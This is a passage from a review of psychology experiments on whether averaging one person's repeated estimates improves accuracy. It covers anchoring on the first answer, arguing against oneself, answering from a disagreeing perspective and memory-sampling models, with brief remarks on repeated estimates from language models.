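Most of Rauhut and Lorenz's questions had no obvious upper limit, while the answers to Vul and Pashler's all had to lie between 0 and 100. Müller-Trede (2011), in *Repeated judgment sampling*, tested three kinds of question on the same people. Students in Barcelona answered twenty questions about the years of historical events, twenty about percentages and twenty about other quantities, such as the depth of the Mediterranean or the number of Zara shops in the city. After an unrelated task they answered all sixty again, this time instructed to consider why their first answer might be wrong. The analysis covers 74 students.

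The table shows the reduction in average logarithmic error for students who received no hints about the possible range. A reduction of 0.03 means the ratio between the estimate and the truth is about 3% closer to one-to-one.

| Type of question | Own two answers | Own answer and another student's | All students' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| Percentages | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
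| Other quantities | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.61 |

For questions about years and percentages, averaging a student's own two answers improved accuracy about a third as much as averaging answers from two students. For other quantities, averaging a student's own answers produced a gain of 0.01, which was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.67), although averaging with another student's answer helped a great deal. Second answers were about as accurate as first answers for all three types of question.

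Müller-Trede suspected that averaging might work because the scale is limited, and gave some students a lower and an upper limit for every question. For the other quantities, the limits reduced the average logarithmic error of first answers from 1.8 to 0.50, or from a factor of about six to a factor of about 1.6. But they didn't make averaging one's own answers any more useful. Müller-Trede instead suggests that a second answer helps when the person has retrieved additional facts. People who know almost nothing about a subject have no more facts to retrieve, though they can still benefit from a stranger's answer.

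This explanation is plausible, but Müller-Trede did not measure what students knew. The result also fits poorly with the gains that Rauhut and Lorenz found on questions of the same general type, about population density and the length of the border. Perhaps the type of question matters less than whether people know something relevant to the particular question.

Müller-Trede also asked 52 students for a third answer. The students could see their first two answers on the screen, and their payment depended only on the third. Only about 10% of them consistently gave something close to the average. More than 30% of the third answers were outside the range of the first two, and those inside it were more often closer to the second than to the first. On the questions about years and percentages, averaging would have reduced the error by 0.03, but the students' own third answers reduced it by 0.008,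 which was not significant. The instructions to question their first answer may still have influenced them.

Averaging a person's repeated estimates can also help little when they know the subject well. Fiechter and Kornell showed 63 people boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds at a time and asked how many there were. Each of six quantities appeared ten times, in random order and with the asterisks in new positions. The squared error, as a proportion of the true number, was about 0.14 for a single estimate and would have fallen to 0.09 if infinitely many estimates from one person were averaged. Another 62 people first practised on 12 boxes with feedback, and their single estimates had an error of only about 0.026. They gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging more of one person's estimates brought no clear improvement, though averaging across people still helped.

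Fiechter and Kornell regard this as strong evidence that averaging one's own answers does not help after training. However, they estimated the possible gain at 0.005, which is small in absolute terms but about a fifth of the remaining error. For their Bayesian analysis, they also assumed beforehand that gains of several tenths were plausible, far more than the total remaining error, which made a result favouring no gain more likely. The task also differs from a repeated quiz question because the new arrangement of the asterisks may itself have changed people's estimates.

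Probability judgments are a separate case. In *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) compared averaging several people's probabilities with averaging several from the same person. Vul and Pashler cite this work as having found no benefit within a person. In *How the "Wisdom of the Inner Crowd" Can Boost Accuracy of Confidence*, Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues interpret it as showing that averaging one person's probabilities improves *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out to be true. For example, 70% of the statements that a well-calibrated person rates as 70% likely are true. Averaging doesn't make the person better at telling true statements from false ones, which would take different knowledge.

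The truth about a single statement is either 0% or 100%, so two probability estimates can never fall on opposite sides of it, and averaging them can beat picking one at random only if the errors are squared. Litvinova and colleagues found in simulations that averaging two confidence judgments improved on the first for both easy and hard questions. In three sets of real judgments, averaging also did better than keeping the higher of the two.

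### What asking for a "different" guess does

Vul and Pashler asked participants for a different guess the second time, which led people who would have repeated their first answer to change it. This makes it harder to attribute their results to simply asking again.

Suppose first answers have a mean squared error of 500, and half of the people would repeat their answer while the other half would make an independent draw. If everyone is free to choose, second answers also have an error of 500. The average of the two answers has an error of 500 for those who repeat and 300 for those who draw again, or 400 overall. Now suppose the experimenter asks for a different answer, and those who would have repeated their answer add random noise with a variance of 100 to it. Their second answers now have an error of 600 and their averages 525. Over the whole group, second answers have an error of 550 and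 averages 412.5. The request alone makes second answers look worse than first answers and averaging look slightly less useful.

But the request could also have the opposite effect, because people who would have repeated a number out of laziness or a wish to seem consistent may think again and make an independent estimate. In the example, the error of the average would then be 300 for everyone. The request can also shift answers in one direction when the first answer is near one end of the scale. For example, the area of the United States is 6.3% of the area of the Pacific, and someone who correctly says 6 has much more room to go higher than lower.

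Indirect comparisons suggest that the wording of the second request may matter. Herzog and Hertwig's control group gave their best estimates of historical dates twice, without being asked to make the second estimate different. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that averaging improved this group's accuracy by only 0.3% on average, and Steegen and colleagues note that the confidence interval extended down to zero. In Vul and Pashler's immediate group and in the replication, averaging reduced the typical error by about 4%. The studies also used different questions and measures of accuracy, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

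In five studies by Gaertig and Simmons, people saw their first guess on the screen and had to enter a different one. Without further prompting, they moved in the right direction between 52% and 64% of the time, and the average of their two guesses was closer to the truth than the first guess in 47% to 55% of cases. These percentages don't reflect the size of the improvements, so averaging could still have reduced the mean squared error if the people who started furthest off improved the most. But someone who uses the procedure on a single question has only about an even chance of improving on their first guess. In most of these studies, Gaertig and Simmons also paid people for the better of their two guesses, which rewards spreading them out, much as the payments in Zürich did.

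None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to give a different guess and others to answer freely, so they can't measure the effect of the request directly. The delayed groups offer a partial check, because people who have forgotten their first answer can't deliberately avoid it. Any harm from having to give a different answer should therefore shrink over three weeks. In Vul and Pashler's data, the second answer's extra error fell from 83 to 68, which is consistent with this. In the replication, it rose from 26 to 72. Unless that rise was chance or reflected differences between the groups, something other than the request must have made the later answers worse.

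## Experiments on the pull of the first answer

People who simply guess again rarely move far from their first answer. In the three experiments that Van de Calseyde and Efendić published in 2025, first and second answers had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78. That alone doesn't prove anchoring, in which the first answer itself pulls on the second. Someone who has forgotten saying 20 may still say 25 because they have always thought the figure was low. To show anchoring, experimenters have to change something that should strengthen or weaken the pull and see whether second answers change.

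### Why a number in mind might attract the next one

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people start from a number they have in mind and adjust it, but not far enough. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, argue that people stop adjusting as soon as they reach a plausible value. When asked at what temperature vodka freezes, for example, people may start from 0°C, where water freezes, and go down until the number seems plausible. If anything from −15°C to −35°C seems plausible to them, they stop near −15°C.

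People's first answer to the airport question already seems right to them, or they wouldn't have given it. Taken literally, this account predicts that people will repeat that answer unless something makes them doubt it, and that if they do doubt it, they will move only to the nearest number they find believable.

Another possible explanation is that giving a first answer makes the facts behind it easier to recall. Anchoring experiments usually begin with a comparison, such as whether more or less than 60% of the world's airports are in the United States. According to Mussweiler and Strack (1999), in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm*, people make the comparison by looking for knowledge that fits the anchor, and that knowledge is then easier to recall when they give their own estimate. On this view, a second answer could stay close to the first even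 if the person had forgotten the number.

Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, add that an anchor should have no extra effect if it brings to mind only what the question would have brought to mind anyway. A person's own first answer probably brings up little else, so showing it to them again should make little difference. However, the evidence that anchors selectively bring information to mind is weaker than it once seemed. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, found no sign of this in four experiments with a test that should reveal it, or in a fifth that used another method.

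People may also want their answers to agree with each other. Tam (2014), in a thesis at the University of Alberta, proposes that people first decide whether the truth is above or below the anchor and then give a number that fits that decision. Tam's theory doesn't involve a wish to look consistent to others, but that wish could also keep people near their first answer, since a very different second answer might make the first look careless. If so, the pull should be strongest when the first answer is on the screen, and many people should repeat it exactly.

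Psychologists disagree about whether anchors that people produce themselves work like anchors that an experimenter provides. When Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, asked people to describe their reasoning, people mentioned adjusting only from anchors they had produced themselves. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The effect of accuracy motivation on anchoring and adjustment*, argue that the important difference is whether people know which way to adjust. Motivating people to be accurate moved their estimates further from both kinds of anchor, but only when they knew the direction. People who didn't know it often believed they had already adjusted too far.

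A first answer has something in common with both kinds of anchor. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) describes Epley and Gilovich's self-generated anchors as numbers that people know to be wrong but close to the truth. Someone who says that 20% of airports are American doesn't know that this is wrong, let alone whether it is too high or too low. In that respect the answer is more like a number from an experimenter, even though the person came up with it. If Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson are right, urging people to try harder the second time won't move their answers much further from the first.

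### Assuming the first answer is wrong

Herzog and Hertwig tried to weaken the pull by having people argue against their first answers, a method they call *dialectical bootstrapping*. In their 2009 experiment, 101 students in Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Fifty of them then saw their first answers again, with instructions to assume that each was wrong, think of a few reasons why, consider whether it was too high or too low, and make another estimate from this new perspective. The other 51 estimated again without seeing their first answers.

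Averaging the two answers reduced the error by 4.1% for students who argued against themselves and by 0.3% for those who simply estimated again. Averaging a student's first answer with another student's reduced it by 7.1%, so arguing with oneself gave somewhat more than half the benefit of asking someone else. The two answers fell on either side of the true date 13.6% of the time when students argued against themselves and 7.9% of the time when they simply estimated again. Arguing against their first answer made 36 of the 50 students more accurate and 12 less accurate.

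The groups also differed in how they could win a prize. The students who argued against themselves knew that only the better of their two answers would count, which encourages bold second guesses. For the others, a randomly chosen answer counted. Herzog and Hertwig therefore ran another plain group of 50 with the better-answer rule. Its gain was 0.7%, so the prize rule doesn't explain the result.

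How Herzog and Hertwig measured the gain is a bigger problem. For each student, they calculated how much averaging improved each of the 40 answers, then took the median of those improvements. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, point out that students in the plain group repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with about 1% in the other group. A repeated answer has an improvement of exactly zero, which falls between the gains and the losses, so enough repeats will make a student's median zero.

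Suppose averaging makes 45% of a student's answers better and 35% worse, and leaves 20% unchanged because the student repeated them. If we rank the gains from lowest to highest, the middle one is zero, so the median gain is zero even though more answers improved than got worse. If the student had changed the repeated answers too, with the same balance of successes and failures, 56% would have improved and the median would be positive. In the real data, the median was zero for 29 of the 51 students in the plain group.

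White and Antonakis instead subtracted each student's median error after averaging from their median error before. By this measure, averaging reduced the error by 5.1 years in both groups, so the advantage of arguing with oneself disappeared. In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig concede that the advantage depends on the measure. But they see nothing wrong with a measure that reflects people's reluctance to change their minds, since the method is meant to overcome that reluctance.

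Both sides have a point, but someone who will use the method many times needs to know the average error, which neither measure gives. Herzog and Hertwig used average errors in a larger experiment published in 2014, in which 284 students answered 20 percentage questions, including Vul and Pashler's eight. They told students in the plain group to imagine that they were just starting the study. Students in a third group had to think of reasons why their estimate might be wrong before entering their first answer, and then argue against it again for the second. Errors and gaps in the table are in percentage points.

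| Group | Error of first | Error of second | Error of average | Typical gap | Bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain second answer | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 6.7 | 14% |
| Argued against first answer | 18.5 | 19.6 | 18.2 | 11.2 | 22% |
| Argued before both answers | 17.0 | 18.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 | 21% |

Arguing against the first answer clearly weakened its pull, since the two answers were further apart and more often fell on opposite sides of the truth. The effect on accuracy was small. Averaging the two answers reduced the error by about 1.9% in the two groups that argued against their first answer, with no measurable reduction in the group that didn't. Herzog and Hertwig estimate a 96% probability that the method has any advantage, but the 95% interval for the size of that advantage runs from slightly below zero to about 4 percentage points.

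The third group's first answers are perhaps the more useful result. Looking for reasons to doubt an estimate before giving it reduced the error by about 1.6 percentage points, while averaging in a second answer afterwards reduced it by less than half a point. Someone with time for only one round of self-criticism would benefit more from doing it before the first answer.

The students who argued against their first answers could see them, while the plain group couldn't. Herzog and Hertwig checked whether this mattered by giving 100 more people the plain instructions and showing half of them their first answers. The typical gap was 5.8 points for those who saw their answers and 6.4 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits the idea that seeing one's own answer brings nothing new to mind. It is also some evidence against a strong wish to look consistent, which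 should have kept people closer to a number they could see. With only 50 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

At the end of the main experiment, all the students saw both of their answers and gave a final one. Of those who had argued with themselves, 62% usually settled on something in between, compared with 41% of the plain group. When students instead picked one of their answers or went outside the range, only 42% of them did better than they would have by averaging.

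### Deciding whether the first guess was too high or too low

Herzog and Hertwig's instructions ask people to consider, among other things, whether their first estimate was too high or too low. Gaertig and Simmons tested what happens when people have to answer that question explicitly, in nine studies with 8,465 participants. They had no firm prediction, since the question might help people notice their mistake, but it usually made averaging less useful.

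They explain why with an imaginary participant called Sally, who has to estimate what percentage of people in a survey prefer psychology to economics. The truth is 55%. Sally's guesses are right on average but vary from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and her first guess happens to be 62. If she guesses again in the same way, she has a 76% chance of landing below 62, simply because most of her possible guesses are lower. She doesn't need to know that 62 was too high. Averaging will help if her second guess is between 34 and 62, which happens about 74% of the time. (Over all her possible first guesses the chance is lower, because guesses that land close to 55 are hard to improve.)

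But if someone asks Sally whether 62 is too high or too low, she may start from 62 and adjust in a random direction, whereas a fresh guess would tend to move in the right direction.

In the first four studies, people estimated the percentage of survey participants who, for example, owned an iPad or preferred cats to dogs. In the fifth, they predicted the winning margins of basketball games. Half of the participants had to say whether the truth was higher or lower than their first guess before they guessed again. A second guess counts as more extreme if it is on the same side of the middle of the scale as the first but further from the middle. After a first guess of 42%, for example, any lower number is more extreme.

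| Study | Average beat first guess: plain | Average beat first guess: with question | More extreme second guess: plain | More extreme second guess: with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1% | 46.5% | 41% | 49% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 49.1% | 29% | 40% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 49.6% | 39% | 46% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 45.6% | 45% | 50% |
| 5 (basketball) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 30% | 44% |

In all five studies, averaging the two guesses beat the first guess less often when people were asked, before guessing again, whether their first guess was too high or too low, though in studies 3 and 4 the drop could be chance. In four of the five, a small advantage for averaging shrank to almost nothing or became a small disadvantage. In Gaertig and Simmons's simulations, people who guess afresh give a more extreme second guess 30% to 43% of the time, whereas people who choose a direction at random do so about half the time.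 The question moved real participants towards the random rate. Most correct answers were near the middle of the scale, and 74% to 78% of first guesses were already too extreme, so a more extreme second guess was usually further from the correct answer.

The question also brought the two guesses closer together. In the first study, the average distance between them fell from 11.3 points to 8.3. The question therefore strengthened the pull of the first guess, as one might expect, since anchoring experiments usually begin by having people compare the true value with a given number. Averaging may have worked less well only because the guesses were so close.

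Two further studies make this unlikely. In the sixth study, half the questions had extreme answers, such as the percentage of participants who own a television (95%). The above-or-below question helped on these. Averaging beat the first guess 57.9% of the time, up from 53.1%, while on the other questions the rate fell from 50.9% to 47.9%. People also don't always choose a direction at random. Someone who has guessed 91% for televisions may feel that televisions are extremely common and go higher, which in this case is correct. In the seventh study, some people had to say whether the truth was above or below 50% rather than their own guess. Their two guesses were also 3 points closer together than those of the plain group, but averaging helped them just as often.

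Even in the plain groups, people did not all seem to guess afresh the second time. If they had, first and second guesses should have been equally accurate overall, but first guesses were significantly more accurate in five of the nine studies and less accurate in one, the basketball study. Gaertig and Simmons suspect that some people ask themselves, without being prompted, whether their first guess was too high or too low.

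It is still unclear why the same question seemed to do no harm in Herzog and Hertwig's experiments. Their students first had to think of reasons, which may have given them some basis for choosing a direction, and they never had to record their choice. The measures also differ, since Gaertig and Simmons counted how often averaging helped and Herzog and Hertwig measured how much it helped. An experiment that separately varied whether people think of reasons and whether they record their choice could settle the matter.

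### Answering as someone who disagrees

People can also move away from their first answer by answering as someone else would. Herzog and Hertwig briefly mention a study of the 2007 Swiss election in which people predicted the result from their own perspective and from that of a dissimilar person. The gains were similar to those from arguing with oneself. Van de Calseyde and Efendić developed the idea in five experiments with 6,425 people (*Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates*, 2022). They asked some participants to picture a friend with very different views from their own and to answer as that friend would.

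They reported that averaging the two answers helped more when people gave the second as a disagreeing friend would than when they just guessed again. Their Behavioral Scientist article, *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, describes two checks. Answering as a friend with whom one usually *agrees* was no better than guessing again, so taking another person's perspective isn't enough. When asked for the most extreme answer they would consider, people imagining a disagreeing friend gave more extreme answers than the rest, which suggests that their first answer anchored them less.

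The same article describes a question on which the method backfired. People estimated what percentage of American adults own a mobile phone, and those who answered as a disagreeing friend ended up with worse averages. The correct answer was 95%, so if someone's first answer is 90% and the friend's is 40%, the average is 65% and the error grows from 5 points to 30.

Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the overall benefit was an illusion. The original analysis had not allowed for the instruction helping on some questions and hurting on others. With thousands of participants but only 6 to 12 questions per experiment, researchers can measure the effect on those questions very precisely and still know little about the effect on others. Van de Calseyde and Efendić later accepted that one of their experiments, with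 880 people and 10 questions, had only a 27% chance of detecting a modest effect under the stricter analysis.

The 2025 experiments used many more questions, and each person answered ten of them twice. The gain is how much averaging the two answers reduces mean squared error compared with the first answer alone.

| Experiment | Questions | Correlation: plain | Correlation: disagreeing | Bracketing: plain | Bracketing: disagreeing | Gain: plain | Gain: disagreeing |
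|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 21% | 36% | 57 | 77 |
| 1b | 120 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 18% | 42% | 44 | 73 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 22% | 35% | 58 | 108 |

The imaginary friend greatly weakened the link between the two answers. The average gain was also larger each time, but it varied so much between questions that the advantage was statistically clear only in experiment 1b, and barely so there.

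Much of the variation came from question difficulty, which Van de Calseyde and Efendić judged by the errors of the first answers. Among the 30 hardest questions, the disagreeing perspective did better than a plain second guess on 20 in experiment 1a and on 22 in experiment 1b. Among the 30 easiest, it did better on only 11 and 9. This is expected because the further the first answer is from the truth, the wider the range of second answers for which averaging helps.

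These two experiments used the same first answers to measure a question's difficulty and to calculate the gain. If people's first answers to a question happened to be poor, the question would look harder and the gain would look larger, which could exaggerate the pattern. Van de Calseyde and Efendić avoided this in Experiment 2 by using the earlier results to choose 15 easy and 15 difficult questions in advance. The disagreeing perspective did better on 13 of the difficult questions and 5 of the easy ones.

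Van de Calseyde and Efendić acknowledge that people might simply have given a very different number, without imagining a friend at all. On a scale from 0 to 100, that could be enough to help with a difficult question. If the truth is 55 and most people say 20, anyone who starts at 20 and moves by 30 points has to move up. This is difficult to apply in practice because people would need to know which questions are hard for them, and Van de Calseyde and Efendić leave open whether people could use confidence or response time to identify them.

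### Estimates in quick succession

Waiting is a gentler way to weaken the first answer's pull, but the three-week experiments gave conflicting results on whether it makes averaging more useful. A wait of minutes may be enough for visual estimates. Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues had 56 people estimate how many objects were on a screen, such as 90 crackers (*Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy*, conference poster, 2025). They estimated each set twice, either on consecutive trials or far apart, for example on trials 3 and 90. Averaging one person's two estimates helped only when they were far apart. Fiechter and Kornell, who also mixed the repetitions in among other trials, had found a gain for untrained people who estimated numbers of asterisks.

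Fading memory of the first number could explain this, but so could a change in attention or in how people scan the screen. The average of two estimates, whether from one person or two, was most accurate when the estimates were of different objects, such as 90 crackers and 90 butterflies. Perhaps people don't connect the butterflies with their answer about the crackers, so the anchor is weaker. But a new picture also gives them something new to look at, so this part of the experiment goes beyond asking the same question twice.

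Language models can produce several estimates with no interval between them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models either for one number or for five weighted estimates in a single response, and then calculated the weighted average of the five. One question was how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. One model's direct answer was 2%, while its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.9%. Jhang ran 45 preplanned tests across six model configurations. Only one confirmed effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking for weights along with the estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Jhang cites research on people's repeated estimates as a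 comparison but does not assume the same mechanism, since a model generates all five numbers in one pass and each can depend on those before it.

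## Experiments on memory and priming between answers

A person who is asked the same question again may remember their earlier answer, which makes the two answers alike, or may recall facts, which can differ from those they recalled the first time. For example, someone answering a question about airports may think of big-city terminals the first time and say 20, then think of private airfields the second time and say 45. Because those answers rest on different facts, their errors partly differ, so averaging them can make the estimate more accurate. When the two answers are similar, experimenters have difficulty telling whether the person remembered the first answer or recalled the same facts twice.

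Herzog and Hertwig describe an experiment from the 1930s in which nobody could remember an earlier answer. Stroop had people rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, and some of them ranked the same set up to 50 times. Averaging more rankings raised the correlation with the true order as much when the rankings came from one person as when they came from different people. This is the best case for asking one person repeatedly, but it's an unusual one. People got new evidence each time they felt the weights. Hardly anyone also has a settled belief about which of several identical-looking weights is heaviest, whereas plenty of people may have believed for years that America has half the world's airports.

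### Answering from a few remembered cases

Many psychologists think that people base an estimate on a small sample of what they know. In the naïve sampling model, which Lindskog (2015) summarises, people call a few cases to mind and treat them as representative of all the others. For example, someone asked the height of an unfamiliar mountain might think of three mountains and answer with their average height.

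Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found in four experiments that people sometimes guessed values they knew to be the least likely. This can happen when people average a small sample. If nearly all the towns in a region are either tiny or very large, someone who thinks of one of each and averages them will guess a medium size, despite knowing that such towns are rare. A model in which people draw a sample limited by short-term memory when asked predicted the results of all four experiments better than one in which they already had a picture of the whole distribution.

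How much a second estimate adds depends on whether people know only a few relevant cases or know many but think of only a few at a time. Someone who knows three cases will think of the same three again, so a second answer adds almost nothing, while someone who knows fifty will probably think of different ones.

In the MinK model, each person remembers only a few cases, and a crowd predicts well because its members remember different ones. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) tested this with predictions about everyday quantities, such as a film's total takings, using each person's answer on one trial to generate the number they saw on the next. The results didn't fit MinK and suggested that individuals know a good deal about how such quantities vary. This gives some reason to expect that averaging one's own answers can help, at least on familiar subjects.

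*How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes a way to estimate how many cases a person uses from the spread of their repeated answers. In the simplest version, a person judges a probability p by the share of N remembered cases that fit, so the variance of the judgments is p(1 − p)/N. If someone's answers average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, N is about 0.25/0.0225, or 11. If the person keeps recalling the same cases, the answers will vary less and the formula will overestimate N.

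People may also adjust the raw count. Proportions in small samples are often extreme, and Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people moderate them with a prior expectation. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give formulas for the mean and variance of the adjusted judgments. If an event has a true probability of 20%, and someone recalls five cases and adds two imaginary ones, one for and one against, their judgments will average 28.6%. Errors here are measured in squared percentage points.

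| Judgments averaged | Error with raw counts | Error with the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 237 |
| 2 | 160 | 155 |
| 3 | 107 | 128 |

The adjustment makes a single judgment more accurate and more stable. But it adds a bias of 8.6 points that averaging can't remove, so with three judgments the raw counts do better.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked four language models the same probability questions, five times each. As with people, the answers varied most when they averaged around 50% and least near 0% or 100%. Larger models gave more consistent answers. Each request was separate, so memory of earlier answers couldn't explain the consistency.

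### Similar answers without remembering the first

In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) argue that people search their own beliefs in small steps, so each idea depends on the one before rather than being an independent draw.

Someone who has briefly seen 24 dots might first consider 30, then 27, then 25. Each new number is usually close to the last, and the search spends more time near plausible numbers. In the model, the person's estimate is the most recent number, because earlier ones depend more on where the search began. If the person is asked again soon afterwards and resumes the search from 25, the second answer will probably be close to the first, even if they have forgotten it.

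The person in the earlier example had a bias of 10 points and a noise variance of 400. If the noise in neighbouring ideas has a correlation of 0.8, the correlation falls to about 0.51 after three steps and 0.11 after ten. Averaging two answers then reduces the mean squared error from 500 to 460 if they are one step apart, to 402 if they are three steps apart and to about 321 if they are ten steps apart. Averaging two independent answers would reduce it to 300. Azarov and colleagues found that averaging helped only when two estimates of the same objects were far apart, which fits this account but fits fading memory of the first number equally well.

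In real judgments, the resemblance can last much longer than in this example. According to *Noise in Cognition*, the noise in people's judgments has substantial long-range autocorrelation, meaning that answers far apart in a series are still related. Zhu and colleagues add that most changes between successive estimates are small but a few are very large. If someone changes nine answers by 2 points and a tenth by 30, the tenth accounts for 96% of the total squared gap. Much of the possible gain or loss from averaging may therefore depend on the few questions on which people change their answers substantially.

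Sanford and Piantadosi (2023), in *Sampling in Approximate Number Perception*, tested repeated estimates where remembering the first answer would have been difficult. They showed 200 people 50 pictures of 5 to 29 dots, each for a quarter of a second, and then, without telling them, showed the same 50 again in a different order. Nobody received feedback. Second estimates were no more accurate than first estimates, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. Averaging still helped, but much less, when Sanford and Piantadosi kept every answer and used a measure less sensitive to outliers.

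People's estimates were also nearly unbiased, so averaging had mostly noise to remove. But they saw each picture twice, whereas someone who answers the airport question again has nothing new to look at. Sanford and Piantadosi point out that the variation could come from seeing, from answering or from both.

### Memory span

Hourihan and Benjamin (2010) tested the idea that people build an estimate from whatever facts they can hold in mind at once. If so, people with a low memory span should give two answers that are more independent of each other, and should gain more from averaging them. Hourihan and Benjamin found that people with lower spans did gain more.

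Based on the statistics Steegen and colleagues report for this study, the whole group gained only 18, with a standard error of about 8. If the 170 people were split into equal halves by span, the halves' gains would have to differ by about 33 to reach statistical significance, with the low-span half gaining about 34 and the high-span half about 2. An analysis using the full range of spans could detect a somewhat smaller difference, but studies this imprecise tend to overestimate the effects they find. Steegen and colleagues' larger replication didn't include a memory test.

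Herzog and Hertwig's explanation is that people with lower memory spans probably retrieve fewer facts for each answer, and two small samples of facts have less in common than two large ones. Suppose each case a person remembers suggests a percentage, these percentages have a variance of 1,200, and the person's bias is 10 points.

| Cases per answer | Error of first answer | Error of average | Gain |
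|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 6 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 12 | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The person who thinks of three cases gains four times as much from averaging two answers as the person who thinks of twelve, because a low memory span leaves more noise for averaging to remove. But the first person's average is still less accurate than a single answer from the second.

Forgetting is another possible explanation. People with lower spans may lose track of their first answer sooner and so feel less pull from it. Some evidence counts against this, though only weakly. Herzog and Hertwig found that showing people their first answers hardly changed how far they moved, and Carragher and Hancock found no significant extra gain when people waited days instead of minutes between face-matching rounds. (After 80 pairs of faces, people may have forgotten most of their decisions within minutes anyway.)

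First answers could help distinguish the two explanations. If low-span people use fewer facts, their first answers should already be noisier than other people's. If they only forget faster, their first answers should be as good as other people's. Another test would be to show everyone their first answers, which should remove the low-span advantage if forgetting causes it. A third possibility is that people who do badly on a memory test also pay less attention to the quiz, which would make their answers noisier regardless of how many facts they can hold in mind. Experimenters could partly rule that out by giving randomly chosen people a string of digits to remember while they estimate.

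### Practice and expertise

In Fiechter and Kornell's experiments with asterisks, people who had practised with feedback each gave such similar estimates from one attempt to the next that averaging them brought no clear gain in accuracy. Fiechter and Kornell suggest that experts tend to use the same information every time, and so should consult other experts rather than make another estimate themselves.

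People may have improved partly because they learned the range of correct answers. The practice and test boxes both contained roughly 50 to 100 asterisks. Someone who had learned only this range and answered 75 every time would have had a squared proportional error of about 0.07, half the untrained group's error of 0.14. The trained group's error was about 0.026, so they had learned more than the range, but the range alone could account for over half of the improvement. Knowing the range would also make answers more alike, since people would no longer consider 30 or 200.

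Twelve trials with asterisks are a poor model of expertise in geography or medicine, though. Real experts also know more facts, and could think of different ones on different occasions. Other experiments would need to test whether their repeated answers are as uniform as those of the people trained on asterisks.

### What a series of questions teaches

Feedback seems to matter a great deal. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who received feedback quickly learned what numbers to expect in a dot-counting task. Sanford and Piantadosi's participants received no feedback and didn't improve between rounds.

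On the eight-question quiz that Steegen and colleagues used, people could gain a lot by learning the typical size of the answers. The correct answers average about 32%, and six of the eight are below 50%. Answering 32 to every question would give a mean squared error of about 280, while answering 50 to every question would give about 620. The students who answered twice in one sitting had an error of 589 on their first answers, only slightly better than always answering 50. If the first round had taught them that most of the answers were fairly low, their second answers could have been much more accurate, but their error rose to 615.

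A series of questions can still change people's answers without teaching them anything about the truth. In *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, Xiang, Graeber and colleagues (2021) studied how perceptual judgments move toward the middle of the set of things being judged. In their model, less confident people respond less to differences in actual size.

This tendency can make individual estimates more accurate. Suppose pictures contain 10, 20 or 30 dots equally often, and people's estimates are unbiased with a noise variance of 36. If they move every estimate a fifth of the way toward 20, the mean squared error falls from 36 to about 26. The answers also become more stable. But people will overestimate the pictures with 10 dots and underestimate those with 30, by 2 dots on average, and asking again won't correct either error. If people are wrong about where the middle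 is, moving their estimates toward it may make them less accurate overall.

People might also drift toward the number they just gave to a different question. In a quiz, moving a tenth of the way toward a previous answer that is 30 points higher would raise the new answer by 3 points, which is small next to a typical error of about 24. If the questions come in the same order both times, the drift will tend to be similar in both rounds, so averaging won't remove it. Shuffling the questions, as Steegen and colleagues did, turns some of the drift into noise that averaging can reduce. Since the drift would affect both rounds, it can't easily explain why second answers in that quiz were worse than first answers.

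### Questions and numbers met in between

A question that someone sees between two attempts might leave a number in mind or prime certain facts. The evidence that numbers can shift estimates is fairly strong, but it comes mostly from experiments in which people first compare the quantity with a given number and then estimate it. Zhu and colleagues note that the shift occurs even when the number is obviously uninformative. They propose that the comparison changes where the person's search for an estimate starts, and that the person answers before moving far enough from that point.

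Those findings may not carry over to the airport quiz, because a question about India's roads doesn't ask anyone to compare the American share of airports with a particular number. Any number it leaves in mind may therefore have much less effect. The evidence that anchors prime matching facts is weaker still, since Harris, Blower and colleagues found no sign of such priming in five experiments. Priming by an intervening question could plausibly explain why someone's second answer differs, but this hasn't been established.

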